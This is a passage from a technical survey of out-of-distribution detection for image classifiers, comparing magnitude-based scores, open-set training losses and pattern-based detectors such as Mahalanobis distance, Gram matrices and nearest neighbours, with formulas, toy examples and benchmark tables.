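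Accuracy can't be the whole cause. In the experiment by Pearce and colleagues with frozen class weights, networks of nearly equal accuracy differed by more than 25 points in AUROC. Accuracy also doesn't explain the effect of label smoothing on the TinyImageNet results well. The earlier changes, up to and including 600 epochs of training with a gradual warm-up, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 82.5% and AUROC from 69.6% to 78.4%, or about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a softer one, then added 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC. It changes the logits that training aims for, so it may affect the score directly.

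Changing the score made little difference on TinyImageNet. For the network trained for 100 epochs, using the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered, from 51.4% to 50.7%, a combined measure that also requires the network to label known images correctly.

### Scores compared at larger scale

Wang and colleagues, including Vaze, later compared many scores and training methods on ImageNet and on sets of closely related classes, such as bird species. They conclude that scores sensitive to magnitude consistently do well. The average AUROCs for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training were as follows.

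| Score | Covariate shift | Novel classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.5% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Maximum logit | 77.9% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Energy | 78.0% | 80.6% | 79.3% |

The overall advantage comes entirely from covariate shift, mostly from ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of known classes. On that set, the maximum logit raises AUROC from 80.5% to 86.7%. The three scores are nearly equal for novel classes. The higher AUROC on ImageNet-R is a disadvantage for a user who wants the detector to accept a painting of a dog.

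With CIFAR-10 classes and a ResNet-18, the magnitude-sensitive scores slightly outperform the softmax probability on both kinds of test. The maximum logit averages an AUROC of 94.4% on unrelated datasets, compared with 93.4% for the softmax probability. On held-out classes, the figures are 90.3% and 88.9%.

Training can weaken the advantage or reverse it. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, so a picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat has a target of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. Wang and colleagues suggest that these divided targets reduce the largest magnitudes. After training with Mixup, the average AUROC on unrelated datasets fell by 5.6 points for the softmax probability, 7.8 for the maximum logit and 11.1 for the energy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, which is another exception to the link between accuracy and detection. On the held-out classes,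 however, all three scores improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### The norm of an earlier block

A detector doesn't have to use the final layer. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, measure the norm in whichever block of the network separates the two groups best. (A block is a small group of layers that a network repeats, or in simpler networks a single convolutional layer.)

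The output of a block is a feature map with M channels, each a grid of activations. For each channel, the method sets negative values to zero, squares the rest, adds them up over all positions and takes the square root. The score is the average over the channels:

$$a_m = \sqrt{\sum_{w,h} \max(z_m(w,h),\, 0)^2}$$

$$\text{FeatureNorm} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m$$

Choosing the block would be easy with a sample of OOD images, but post-hoc detectors usually have none. Yu and colleagues make substitutes by cutting each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. The shuffled image keeps the colours and textures but no longer shows a whole object.

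1. Compute the FeatureNorm of a training image in every block.
2. Compute it again for the shuffled version of the same image.
3. Divide the first number by the second, and average this ratio over the training images.
4. Choose the block with the largest average.

If a dog photograph has a norm of 6 in one block and its shuffled version has 5, the ratio is 1.2. If the norms in the next block are 8 and 4, the ratio is 2, so that block separates the original photograph from the shuffled one much more clearly. In use, the detector computes the norm only in the chosen block, and the threshold again accepts 95% of known images.

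An earlier block can detect unfamiliar images better than the last block. Cross-entropy rewards a long **z** for every training image, and Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the last block respond strongly to unfamiliar images too. In their ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers had a low norm in every block except the last. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the largest activation in each block differed clearly between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images early in the network, but less so later.

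Using a block that is too early causes the opposite problem. Early blocks detect edges, so a detailed image of a room produces a large norm in them whether or not it resembles the training data. The image's norm falls in later blocks, whose filters respond to more specific patterns. The best block is therefore usually a late one, though not always the last. The table compares the block norm with the energy score, averaged over six unrelated datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

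| Known data | Network | Chosen block | AUROC, energy | AUROC, block norm | FPR95, energy | FPR95, block norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Second to last | 94.1% | 94.4% | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | Second to last | 92.0% | 97.3% | 28.7% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | Third to last | 91.7% | 91.2% | 46.5% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Second to last | 86.2% | 91.6% | 58.4% | 35.5% |
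| ImageNet | VGG-16 | Last | 88.1% | 94.1% | 53.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | Last | 87.5% | 90.3% | 61.6% | 35.6% |

The method selected the last block in VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, and FPR95 still fell by 26 points in both. Much of the improvement must therefore come from using the feature map instead of the logits, not from using an earlier block.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. In ResNet-18, the block norm has an AUROC of 98.7% on house numbers, compared with 94.1% for the energy. On the scene photographs of Places, the norm has 84.6% and the energy 90.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity, since house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images and scenes are about as complex. The norm therefore partly measures how much detail an image contains. They found that known images of low quality also tend to have a low norm, so the detector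 will reject some of them.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 benefit less than some other networks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the position of batch normalization in each block. When they rebuilt ResNet-18 with normalization before the convolution instead of after it, the average FPR95 of the block norm fell from 25.7% to 21.0%.

They also combined the two sources of information. A logit is the length of **z** times the length of a weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. They replaced the length of **z** with the norm of the chosen block and kept the other two factors. In ResNet-18, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 29.7% to 17.6%, which was better than either score alone. In WideResNet-28, the FPR95 fell only from 28.7% to 24.0%, while the block norm alone achieved 13.5%.

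### Counting the units that are switched off

Park and colleagues also use the final layer but object that its norm omits half of the evidence. In their hidden classifier, the units that stay inactive for a dog photograph are also evidence that it shows a dog, but these units add nothing to the norm.

Their negative-aware norm recovers this by dividing the sum of the activations by the number of units that are on:

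$$\text{negative-aware norm} = \frac{\|\mathbf{z}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{z}\|_0}$$

Here ‖**z**‖₁ is the L1 norm and ‖**z**‖₀ is the number of activations that aren't zero. For ReLU outputs, the score is the average activation of the active units. If a known image has 100 active units whose activations sum to 80, its score is 0.8. An OOD image with the same L1 norm spread over 200 active units scores 0.4.

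In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, known images did have fewer active units than OOD images. This seems to contradict Dietterich and Guyer, who found more active features in known images than in novel ones. But they counted only activations above 1, while Park and colleagues count everything above zero. Both can be true if known images produce a few strong activations and unfamiliar ones produce many weak ones. (The two papers also used different networks.)

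The correction matters enormously on ImageNet. The table gives averages over several unrelated or partly related datasets, with and without the division.

| Known data | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware norm | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 94.9% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet | 58.0% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 31.6% |

In the ImageNet network, nearly all of the signal comes from the number of active units. Park and colleagues trained this network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and added the classification layer afterwards. The norm may well be more useful in an ImageNet network trained with cross-entropy from the start.

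In the same network, the maximum logit has an AUROC of 90.0% and the energy 90.4%, so the negative-aware norm is about two points better without using the class weights. On photographs of textures, however, the norm reaches only 88.1%, while a method based on distances to the training data reaches 97.0%. Park and colleagues therefore also combine the two by dividing the distance by the negative-aware norm. An image then counts as unfamiliar if it is far from the training data, if its active units respond weakly, or both. With this distance method, the combination has an average AUROC of 93.4%.

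The score needs no labels. When Park and colleagues trained the ImageNet network without labels, the score still had an average AUROC of 87.6%. Its average was 93.7% when all the known images belonged to a single CIFAR-10 class and the other nine classes were novel.

Dividing by the number of active units doesn't fix every failure of the norm. It helps when an unfamiliar image activates too many units, but in the invented network the cart activates only one. The horse with the cart has activations of 4 and 3, so its score is 3.5, the same as the dog's.

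### What average pooling discards

Each entry of **z** is usually the average of a whole feature map, so it doesn't show whether the filter responded strongly in one place or weakly everywhere. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference helps identify OOD images.

| Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 4 |

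Average pooling gives both maps a value of 1, although the first could come from a filter that weakly matched patterns across the whole image and the second from a filter that detected a dog's muzzle in one corner.

DAVIS goes back to the maps and computes a new feature vector in one of two ways. The first replaces each average with the maximum of its channel. The second adds a multiple of the channel's standard deviation σ to its average μ:

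$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{DAVIS}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \gamma\, \boldsymbol{\sigma}$$

The constant γ sets how much weight the spread gets. The method then passes the new vector through the network's existing final layer and computes the energy or another score from the resulting logits. The class prediction can still use the ordinary averages, so accuracy doesn't drop.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues found that the gap between known images and textures was consistently larger for maximum activations than for average activations. Some of this is because maxima are larger than averages. If known images have a mean of 1 and a maximum of 8, and textures have half of each, the gap is 0.5 for the means and 4 for the maxima, but the ratio is the same. The energy scores of the two groups also overlapped less with the maxima, which is stronger evidence that maxima separate the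 groups better.

With ImageNet as the known data, DAVIS lowered FPR95 on five far OOD datasets by an average of 7.9% in ResNet-50 and about 16% in ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. These are relative reductions from the best earlier method's FPR95. For near OOD images, which are the hardest to detect, the reductions were 2.6% and 12.0%.

The largest improvement came in Swin-B, a transformer. When Hassan and colleagues combined DAVIS with a score that measures the distance to the nearest training images, FPR95 fell from 69.1% to 37.2%. The version with maxima reduced it only to 66.7%. Because a distance depends on the whole vector, this result supports keeping the spatial information but doesn't show that magnitude carries it.

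### Training that enlarges the gap

The detectors described so far use the difference in length that the network already produces. Dhamija and colleagues' two-part method trains the network to enlarge this difference using sample unknowns, which are images from classes that the network should reject.

The first, the entropic open-set loss, leaves the usual cross-entropy in place for known images. For a sample unknown, it asks for equal probabilities:

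$$J_E = \begin{cases} -\log p_c & \text{for a known image of class } c \\ -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j & \text{for a sample unknown} \end{cases}$$

The second line is smallest when all the logits are equal. Without biases, a **z** of zero achieves this, but so does any **z** that is perpendicular to every class weight vector, however long it is. A small turn away from such a direction could make the network confident again. The Objectosphere loss therefore adds a penalty on the length itself:

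$$J_R = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|\mathbf{z}\|,\, 0)^2 & \text{for a known image} \\ \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 & \text{for a sample unknown} \end{cases}$$

The constant ξ is the minimum length for known images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If ξ is 8, the dog in the invented network, with a length of 5, has a penalty of 3², or 9, which falls to zero once its length reaches 8. If the horse serves as a sample unknown, its penalty is 10 and falls to zero only when its length is zero. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, with this penalty added, zero length is the only minimum for such images.

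They tested both losses on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as the sample unknowns. The network had only two final-layer activations. The table gives the mean length of **z** and its standard deviation for known digits and for unknown images not used in training.

| Loss | Known digits | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no sample unknowns | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 |
| Entropic open-set | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 2.5 |
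| Objectosphere | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.2 ± 4.7 |

After ordinary training, the feature vectors of known digits are about 3 times as long as those of unknown images. The entropic loss alone raises this ratio to about 33, and adding the length penalty raises it to about 35. The penalty mainly makes the vectors of known digits longer again.

Dhamija and colleagues measure the benefit by setting the threshold so that the detector accepts one unknown image in a thousand, then calculating the share of known digits that it both accepts and classifies correctly. With Devanagari characters as the unknowns, this share is 0% after ordinary training and 91.1% with the Objectosphere loss. Adding a separate "background" class for the letters, a common alternative, gives 44.0%.

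The gains are smaller on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 as sample unknowns and tested on the other half. When the detector accepts one unknown image in a hundred, the share of known images it accepts and classifies correctly rises from 23.4% with ordinary training to 36.0% with the Objectosphere loss. Multiplying the softmax probability by the length of **z** raises the share to 43.3%, so the length contains information that the softmax probability lacks.

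*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) applies the method to a small network placed on top of an existing face recognizer. The lengths for enrolled and unknown people overlapped less than with softmax training. Background regions that a face detector had mistaken for faces most often had lengths near zero, but they still occurred at every length. Image quality also affected the length, so a poor photograph of an enrolled person can be mistaken for one of a stranger.

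How well this training works depends on the sample unknowns. In the digit experiment, training with letters also helped the network reject CIFAR-10 photographs, but training with those photographs didn't help it reject letters. Letters share strokes with digits, so the network has to learn finer distinctions to give them a short **z**. Photographs are so different from digits that the network can reject them without learning those distinctions.

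The same difficulty affects Outlier Exposure, a widely used method that also trains the network to give equal probabilities to sample outliers, but without the length penalty. In the small-scale tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit on unrelated datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%. At larger scale, it did worse than ordinary training. Averaged over ten tests with a ResNet-50, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 82.7% after ordinary training, 79.1% when the outliers came from Places and 74.0% when they came from YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. (These are averages of the individual results; the paper prints 78.9% and 71.5% for the last two.)

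Wang and colleagues found that the outliers in the small-scale tests overlapped with the test images in feature space, which explains much of the success in those tests. They also found it hard to choose outliers that represent the full range of inputs a large classifier might receive. Using Places images as outliers raised AUROC slightly on ImageNet's own novel classes, from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier set and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the harder one. But it lowered AUROC from 88.3% to 79.2% on the easier set of novel bird species.

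## Detectors that measure the pattern

The horse with the cart has a **z** as long as the dog's, so a detector that measures only length accepts it. A detector can detect that fur and wheels never occur together in the training images only if it has a record of normal combinations. The methods below keep different records, from one average per class to the activations of every training image.

### Average logits for each class

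*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) presents OpenMax, which stores a single average per class, computed from the logits instead of **z**. The paper calls the logits the penultimate layer because it counts the softmax as the last one. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually produces high logits for other sharks and large fish too, and low ones for baseballs. An image with a high hammerhead logit but low logits for the related classes is suspicious, even if the softmax gives hammerhead a high probability.

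The preparation takes three steps for each class:

1. Average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

The fitted curve turns the distance of a new image into a probability P that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then reduces the ten largest logits. It multiplies the logit in rank i by

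$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{10 - i}{10} \, P_i$$

and adds everything it removes to a new logit for "unknown". If the largest logit is 10 and its P is 0.9, then ω is 0.19. The logit drops to 1.9, and the other 8.1 goes to the unknown class. The softmax runs over the known classes and the unknown one, and the detector rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The formula here follows the paper's description. The printed algorithm has 1 − P where P should be, which would penalise images for being close to the average.)

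Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of novel classes and 15,000 synthetic "fooling" images made to produce high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than thresholding the softmax probability did with the best threshold. It works especially well on the fooling images, which raise the logit of one class without adjusting the logits of related classes.

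OpenMax has more trouble with a novel class that resembles a known one. An unfamiliar kind of shark may raise the same logits as a known shark, only less strongly, and so stay close to the known class's average logits. Bendale and Boult keep the threshold on the winning probability for this reason. OpenMax also can't detect changes in **z** that don't affect the logits.

### Averages and covariance of the activations

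Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, go back to **z** and record how its entries vary together. They store the average **μ**_c of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \sum_{i \,\in\, c} (\mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)(\mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}$$

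The score of a new image is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$M(\mathbf{z}) = \max_c \, - (\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top} \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)$$

The inverse matrix divides each deviation by how much known images usually vary in that direction. Suppose a network has only two final-layer units, one for muzzles and one for fur. For dogs, both units have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8.

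| Image | Muzzle, fur | Length of **z** | Euclidean distance from average | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average dog | 3, 3 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both strong | 4, 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Strong muzzle, weak fur | 4, 2 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Both weak | 2, 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Both very weak | 1, 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The feature vector of the image in the third row has an ordinary length. The Euclidean distance can't distinguish this image from the second and fourth, but the Mahalanobis distance can, because a strong muzzle activation with a weak fur activation is rare among dogs. If the dog's weight vector points along the class average, the image also has the same dog logit as the average dog.

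The last two rows show that the distance can miss weak activations. Activations for dog images often vary in overall strength, so weak ones add little to the distance, and a deviation below the mean adds no more than an equally large one above it. The last image's activation vector is a third of the usual length, yet its distance is smaller than that of the image with the unusual combination. The maximum logit would rank these two images in the opposite order.

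Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes is partly a practical necessity. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than there are features is rank-deficient, so it has no inverse. ImageNet has about 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class and ResNet-50 has 2,048 final-layer activations, so no class has enough images for an invertible matrix of its own. Pooling the classes solves this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the pooled matrix still differs from the covariance of the whole dataset, because each image's deviation is measured from its own class average.

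Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, because other distributions lead to the same form, and they claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as the softmax.

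In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the distance in the final layer separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. The distance's AUROC rose to 99.1% when the detector also changed each image slightly in the direction that increases the score and took a weighted sum of the distances in several layers.

### The units that respond most

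Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the Unknown*, store much less. For each class, they average the activation vectors and keep only the positions of the K largest entries, which they call the extreme value signature. They do the same for a new image and count the positions that the two signatures share:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_c \left( 1 - \frac{\text{number of shared positions}}{K} \right)$$

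With K = 2 in the invented network, the dog's signature is muzzle and fur, and the cat's is pointed ears and fur. The truck has only one active unit, so it has no two-unit signature. The horse with the cart has fur and wheels, so it shares one unit with the dog and one with the cat, and its novelty is 0.5. The horse on its own has fur and a weak muzzle, the same two units as the dog, so its novelty is 0, although the length of **z** would identify it as out-of-distribution.

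A second version compares the order of the units as well as their identity. It adds up how many places each of the image's top K units has moved relative to the class average. Muzzle comes first and fur second for the dog, while fur comes first and muzzle second for the horse, so each unit moves one place and the total is 2.

They tested both versions on ImageNet classes, using an AlexNet that other researchers had trained to recognise scenes. The network had therefore never learned any of the classes. A class is "known" only in the sense that the detector had 100 sample images from which to compute the class average. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of known and novel classes.

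| Score | 10 known, 10 novel | 50 known, 50 novel | 500 known, 500 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to nearest class average | 71.7% | 62.5% | 54.0% |
| Sum of the largest activations | 71.6% | 62.3% | not tested |
| Signature | 71.7% | 63.1% | 54.6% |
| Signature with order | 71.9% | 63.1% | 54.4% |

Schultheiss and colleagues conclude that the values of the activations can be ignored when their relative order is known. The table supports this, but it supports ignoring the order and keeping the values almost as well. The score in the second row uses only how strongly units respond, not which ones, and it is less than a point behind. The paper reports the best K for each score, chosen after trying many, so differences this small mean little. With 500 known classes, every score tested is close to chance.

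### On-off patterns

A signature always marks the same number of units. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a 2018 method by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka that instead writes 1 for every active unit and 0 for every inactive one. The detector stores the patterns that occur in training in a binary decision diagram, a graph that saves space by merging the parts that patterns share. It then checks whether a new image's pattern matches a stored one or differs from one in only a few units (the number of differing units is called the Hamming distance).

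| Image | Muzzle, ears, fur, wheels | Closest training pattern | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 0 1 0 | Dog | 0 |
| Cat | 0 1 1 0 | Cat | 0 |
| Truck | 0 0 0 1 | Truck | 0 |
| Horse | 1 0 1 0 | Dog | 0 |
| Horse pulling a cart | 0 0 1 1 | Truck | 1 |

Multiplying **z** by any positive number doesn't change the pattern, so binarizing at zero discards the magnitude. The horse then has the same pattern as the dog. The horse with the cart differs by only one unit, so a detector that tolerates one difference would accept it.

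A higher threshold recovers some of the lost information. If a unit counts as active only above 1.5, the muzzle unit is inactive for the horse, and the horse's pattern no longer matches the dog's. Some methods set the threshold at a percentile of the activations. Others use two digits per unit to distinguish four ranges, but then the Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two activations are. With the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second and third ranges are adjacent but differ in both digits.

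Where the detector measures the pattern matters as much as the threshold. In a convolutional layer, each position of each map has its own digit, so shifting the dog by a few pixels can change many of them. Averaging each map removes this problem, but an entry of **z** is then zero only if its filter was inactive everywhere in the image, so one faint match in a corner counts as "on". Schultheiss and colleagues tested their signatures on layers from the fourth convolutional layer to the last layer and got the highest overall accuracy from the first fully connected one.

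In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) replace the single digit with a value that combines a unit's output with its influence on the network's decision. They score an image by how well the training data cover these values, and report better results than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Pairs of channels

All of these records treat a unit as a single number and ignore where in the image it responds. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, record which channels respond in the same places. They write a layer's feature maps as a matrix **F**, with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute its Gram matrix:

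$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{F}^{\top}$$

Each entry is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels. In the following example, both images have the same average activations, and so the same **z**.

| Image | Muzzle map | Fur map | Averages | Gram entry for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle surrounded by fur | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 8 |
| Muzzle and fur apart | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

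To give more weight to strong activations, they also compute versions of higher order. They raise every activation to the power p, compute the Gram matrix and take the p-th root of each entry:

$$\mathbf{G}^{p} = \left( \mathbf{F}^{p} \, {\mathbf{F}^{p}}^{\top} \right)^{1/p}$$

At order 1, a feature map with values 4, 0, 0, 0 and one with values 2, 2, 2, 2 both give 16 when paired with themselves. At order 2, the first still gives 16, but the second gives 8. Sastry and Oore used orders 1 to 10 and found that the higher orders helped considerably.

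For each class, layer and order, the detector stores the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to the class. A new image's entry adds nothing to the score if it falls inside the range for its predicted class. Otherwise it adds the relative distance to the nearest limit:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le g \le \max \\ (\min - g)\,/\,|\min| & \text{if } g < \min \\ (g - \max)\,/\,|\max| & \text{if } g > \max \end{cases}$$

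If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 12 has a deviation of 0.2 and a value of 1 has a deviation of 0.5. The detector sums these deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average on held-out known images so that no layer dominates, and adds the results across layers. It needs no OOD images at any stage.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs, so the full method requires a lot of computing resources. Sastry and Oore add up each row of the matrix and store ranges for the 512 sums instead. This changed their results by less than 0.5%.

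Gram matrices retain information about magnitude, since halving every activation divides every entry by four. But checking entries against their training ranges often can't detect weak activations. After a ReLU no entry can be negative, so if a single training image had a zero in some entry, no value there can fall below the range. One unusual training image can also raise the range's maximum. And because the detector checks each entry separately, it can miss an image whose entries are all within range but form a combination that no training image had.

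### The nearest training images

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids summarizing altogether and stores the **z** of every training image. Sun, Ming and colleagues introduced the version in common use in 2022. It first scales each vector to length one, then measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest training image. For two vectors **u** and **v** of length one,

$$\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

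so the distance depends only on the angle between them. A **z** and half of that **z** become the same vector, and the magnitude is gone.

Suppose the invented network has one training image of each class. The horse has a cosine of 0.82 with the dog, so its distance is 0.60. The horse with the cart has a cosine of 0.6 with the truck, so its distance is 0.89. Both distances stand out because an image of a known class would have a distance close to zero. But an image whose activations have exactly the same proportions as the dog's, at a tenth of the strength, also has a distance of zero.

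Discarding magnitude can help detection, even though weak activations are a sign of OOD images. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) explain why in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. An unusually long **z** can receive a low density estimate just because of its length, and it can also lie far from its neighbours. A photograph that shows a cat very clearly may produce such a **z**, and the detector would wrongly reject it. Scaling **z** to length one prevents this.

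Their own detector replaces the neighbours with a normalizing flow, a second network that learns how densely the training vectors fill each region. Scaling the vectors first substantially improved its detection of far OOD images. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it detected textures with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 86.8% for the energy score. The energy score did better on photographs of plants and animals, with 90.6% compared with 81.8% for the flow.

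They also found that the scaled vectors of known images lie in denser regions when the original **z** was longer. Direction and length are thus related in practice, so the scaled vectors still carry some information about the original length.

A more accurate model of the training data isn't necessarily a better detector. Training one flow for 999 further epochs lowered its AUROC on house numbers from 96.1% to 84.4%. As the flow fitted the training images more closely, new images of known classes also began to look unusual.

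### Ranges of channel statistics

Storing every training image takes a lot of space for large datasets. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) store ranges instead, building on a monitor that Henzinger and colleagues proposed in 2020. A bounding box is the set of points in which every variable lies between its lowest and highest value in a group of training images.

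One box per class would miss unusual combinations. In the two-unit example, suppose the training dogs run from (2, 2) to (4, 4) along the diagonal. Their box spans 2 to 4 in both units, so it contains the image with a muzzle of 4 and fur of 2. If the detector first splits the dogs into groups with weaker and stronger activations, one box spans 2 to 3 in both units and the other spans 3 to 4, and the image is outside both. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore divide each class into about as many groups as the square root of its number of training images.

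For each channel in the last one or two convolutional layers, the detector records the share of positions with a positive value, the lowest value and the highest value, all before the ReLU. It also includes **z**. It scales **z**, the lowest values and the highest values to length one, so it too is mostly insensitive to overall magnitude.

The basic score counts how many variables fall outside the closest box of the predicted class. A second version computes this count for every class and averages the counts, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If an image falls outside 10 limits for dog and 60 for cat, and the network gives these classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted score is 30 instead of 10. (In this detector, a higher score means less familiar.)

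The weighting made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1% on far OOD images and from 75.5% to 78.6% on near ones. Part of this gain comes from the softmax, because an uncertain prediction brings in the boxes of classes that the image doesn't fit.

Tests with different layers and statistics show that detecting far OOD images requires different activation records from detecting near ones. The table gives the AUROC of the basic score in a ResNet-18.

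| Variables in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **z** only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| **z** and last two convolutional layers | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| **z** and last four convolutional layers | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |
| Share of active positions only | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |

Earlier layers help detect far OOD images, which differ from the known images in texture and colour as well as content. With CIFAR-100, they make near OOD detection worse, probably because near OOD images have similar edges and textures to the known ones, so the extra limits add only noise. The last row, which contains only on-off information, is the best of the four for far images with CIFAR-10 and the worst for near images with CIFAR-100.

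### Putting some magnitude back

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines a nearest-neighbour detector with a second record that keeps some information about the activations' magnitude. It takes the highest and lowest values over all channels and positions before each activation layer, so a network with 20 such layers gives 40 numbers per image. It transforms these numbers to make their distribution more symmetrical, then stores one average and one covariance matrix for all training images, regardless of class.

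For a new image, the detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from these extremes, with a constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable. It converts this distance and the nearest-neighbour distance into log scores and adds them. The nearest-neighbour distance uses **z** scaled to length one, as before. The table gives the AUROC of each part and of the sum, for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

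| Known data | OOD images | Extremes only | Neighbours only | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

On average, the extremes detect OOD inputs less well than the neighbours, but they are better at detecting house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they reach 99.7% on house numbers, compared with 92.7% for the neighbours. They are poor at near-OOD detection, and with CIFAR-100, adding them to the neighbours makes the result worse. The sum gives the two parts equal weight, so it can't favour the better one.

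Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the benefit to magnitude and to information from earlier layers, both of which the scaled **z** lacks. Their experiments don't separate the two effects. A version with extremes from the last layer alone would show how much magnitude contributes.

They also tried the method on scanned documents. Of 500 test images, the neighbours alone got 79 wrong and COMBOOD 39.

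### Storage and running time

The records differ greatly in size. The next table shows what each method stores for a ResNet-18 with 512 final-layer activations, trained on the ten classes and 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Record | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Average logits and three Weibull parameters per class | 130 numbers |
| Extreme value signatures | 51 unit positions per class (the top tenth) | 510 numbers |
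| Gram matrices, row sums | Ranges for ten orders per class | 102,400 numbers per 512-channel layer |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and one covariance matrix | 267,264 numbers |
| Bounding boxes | About 70 boxes per class | About 5 million numbers |
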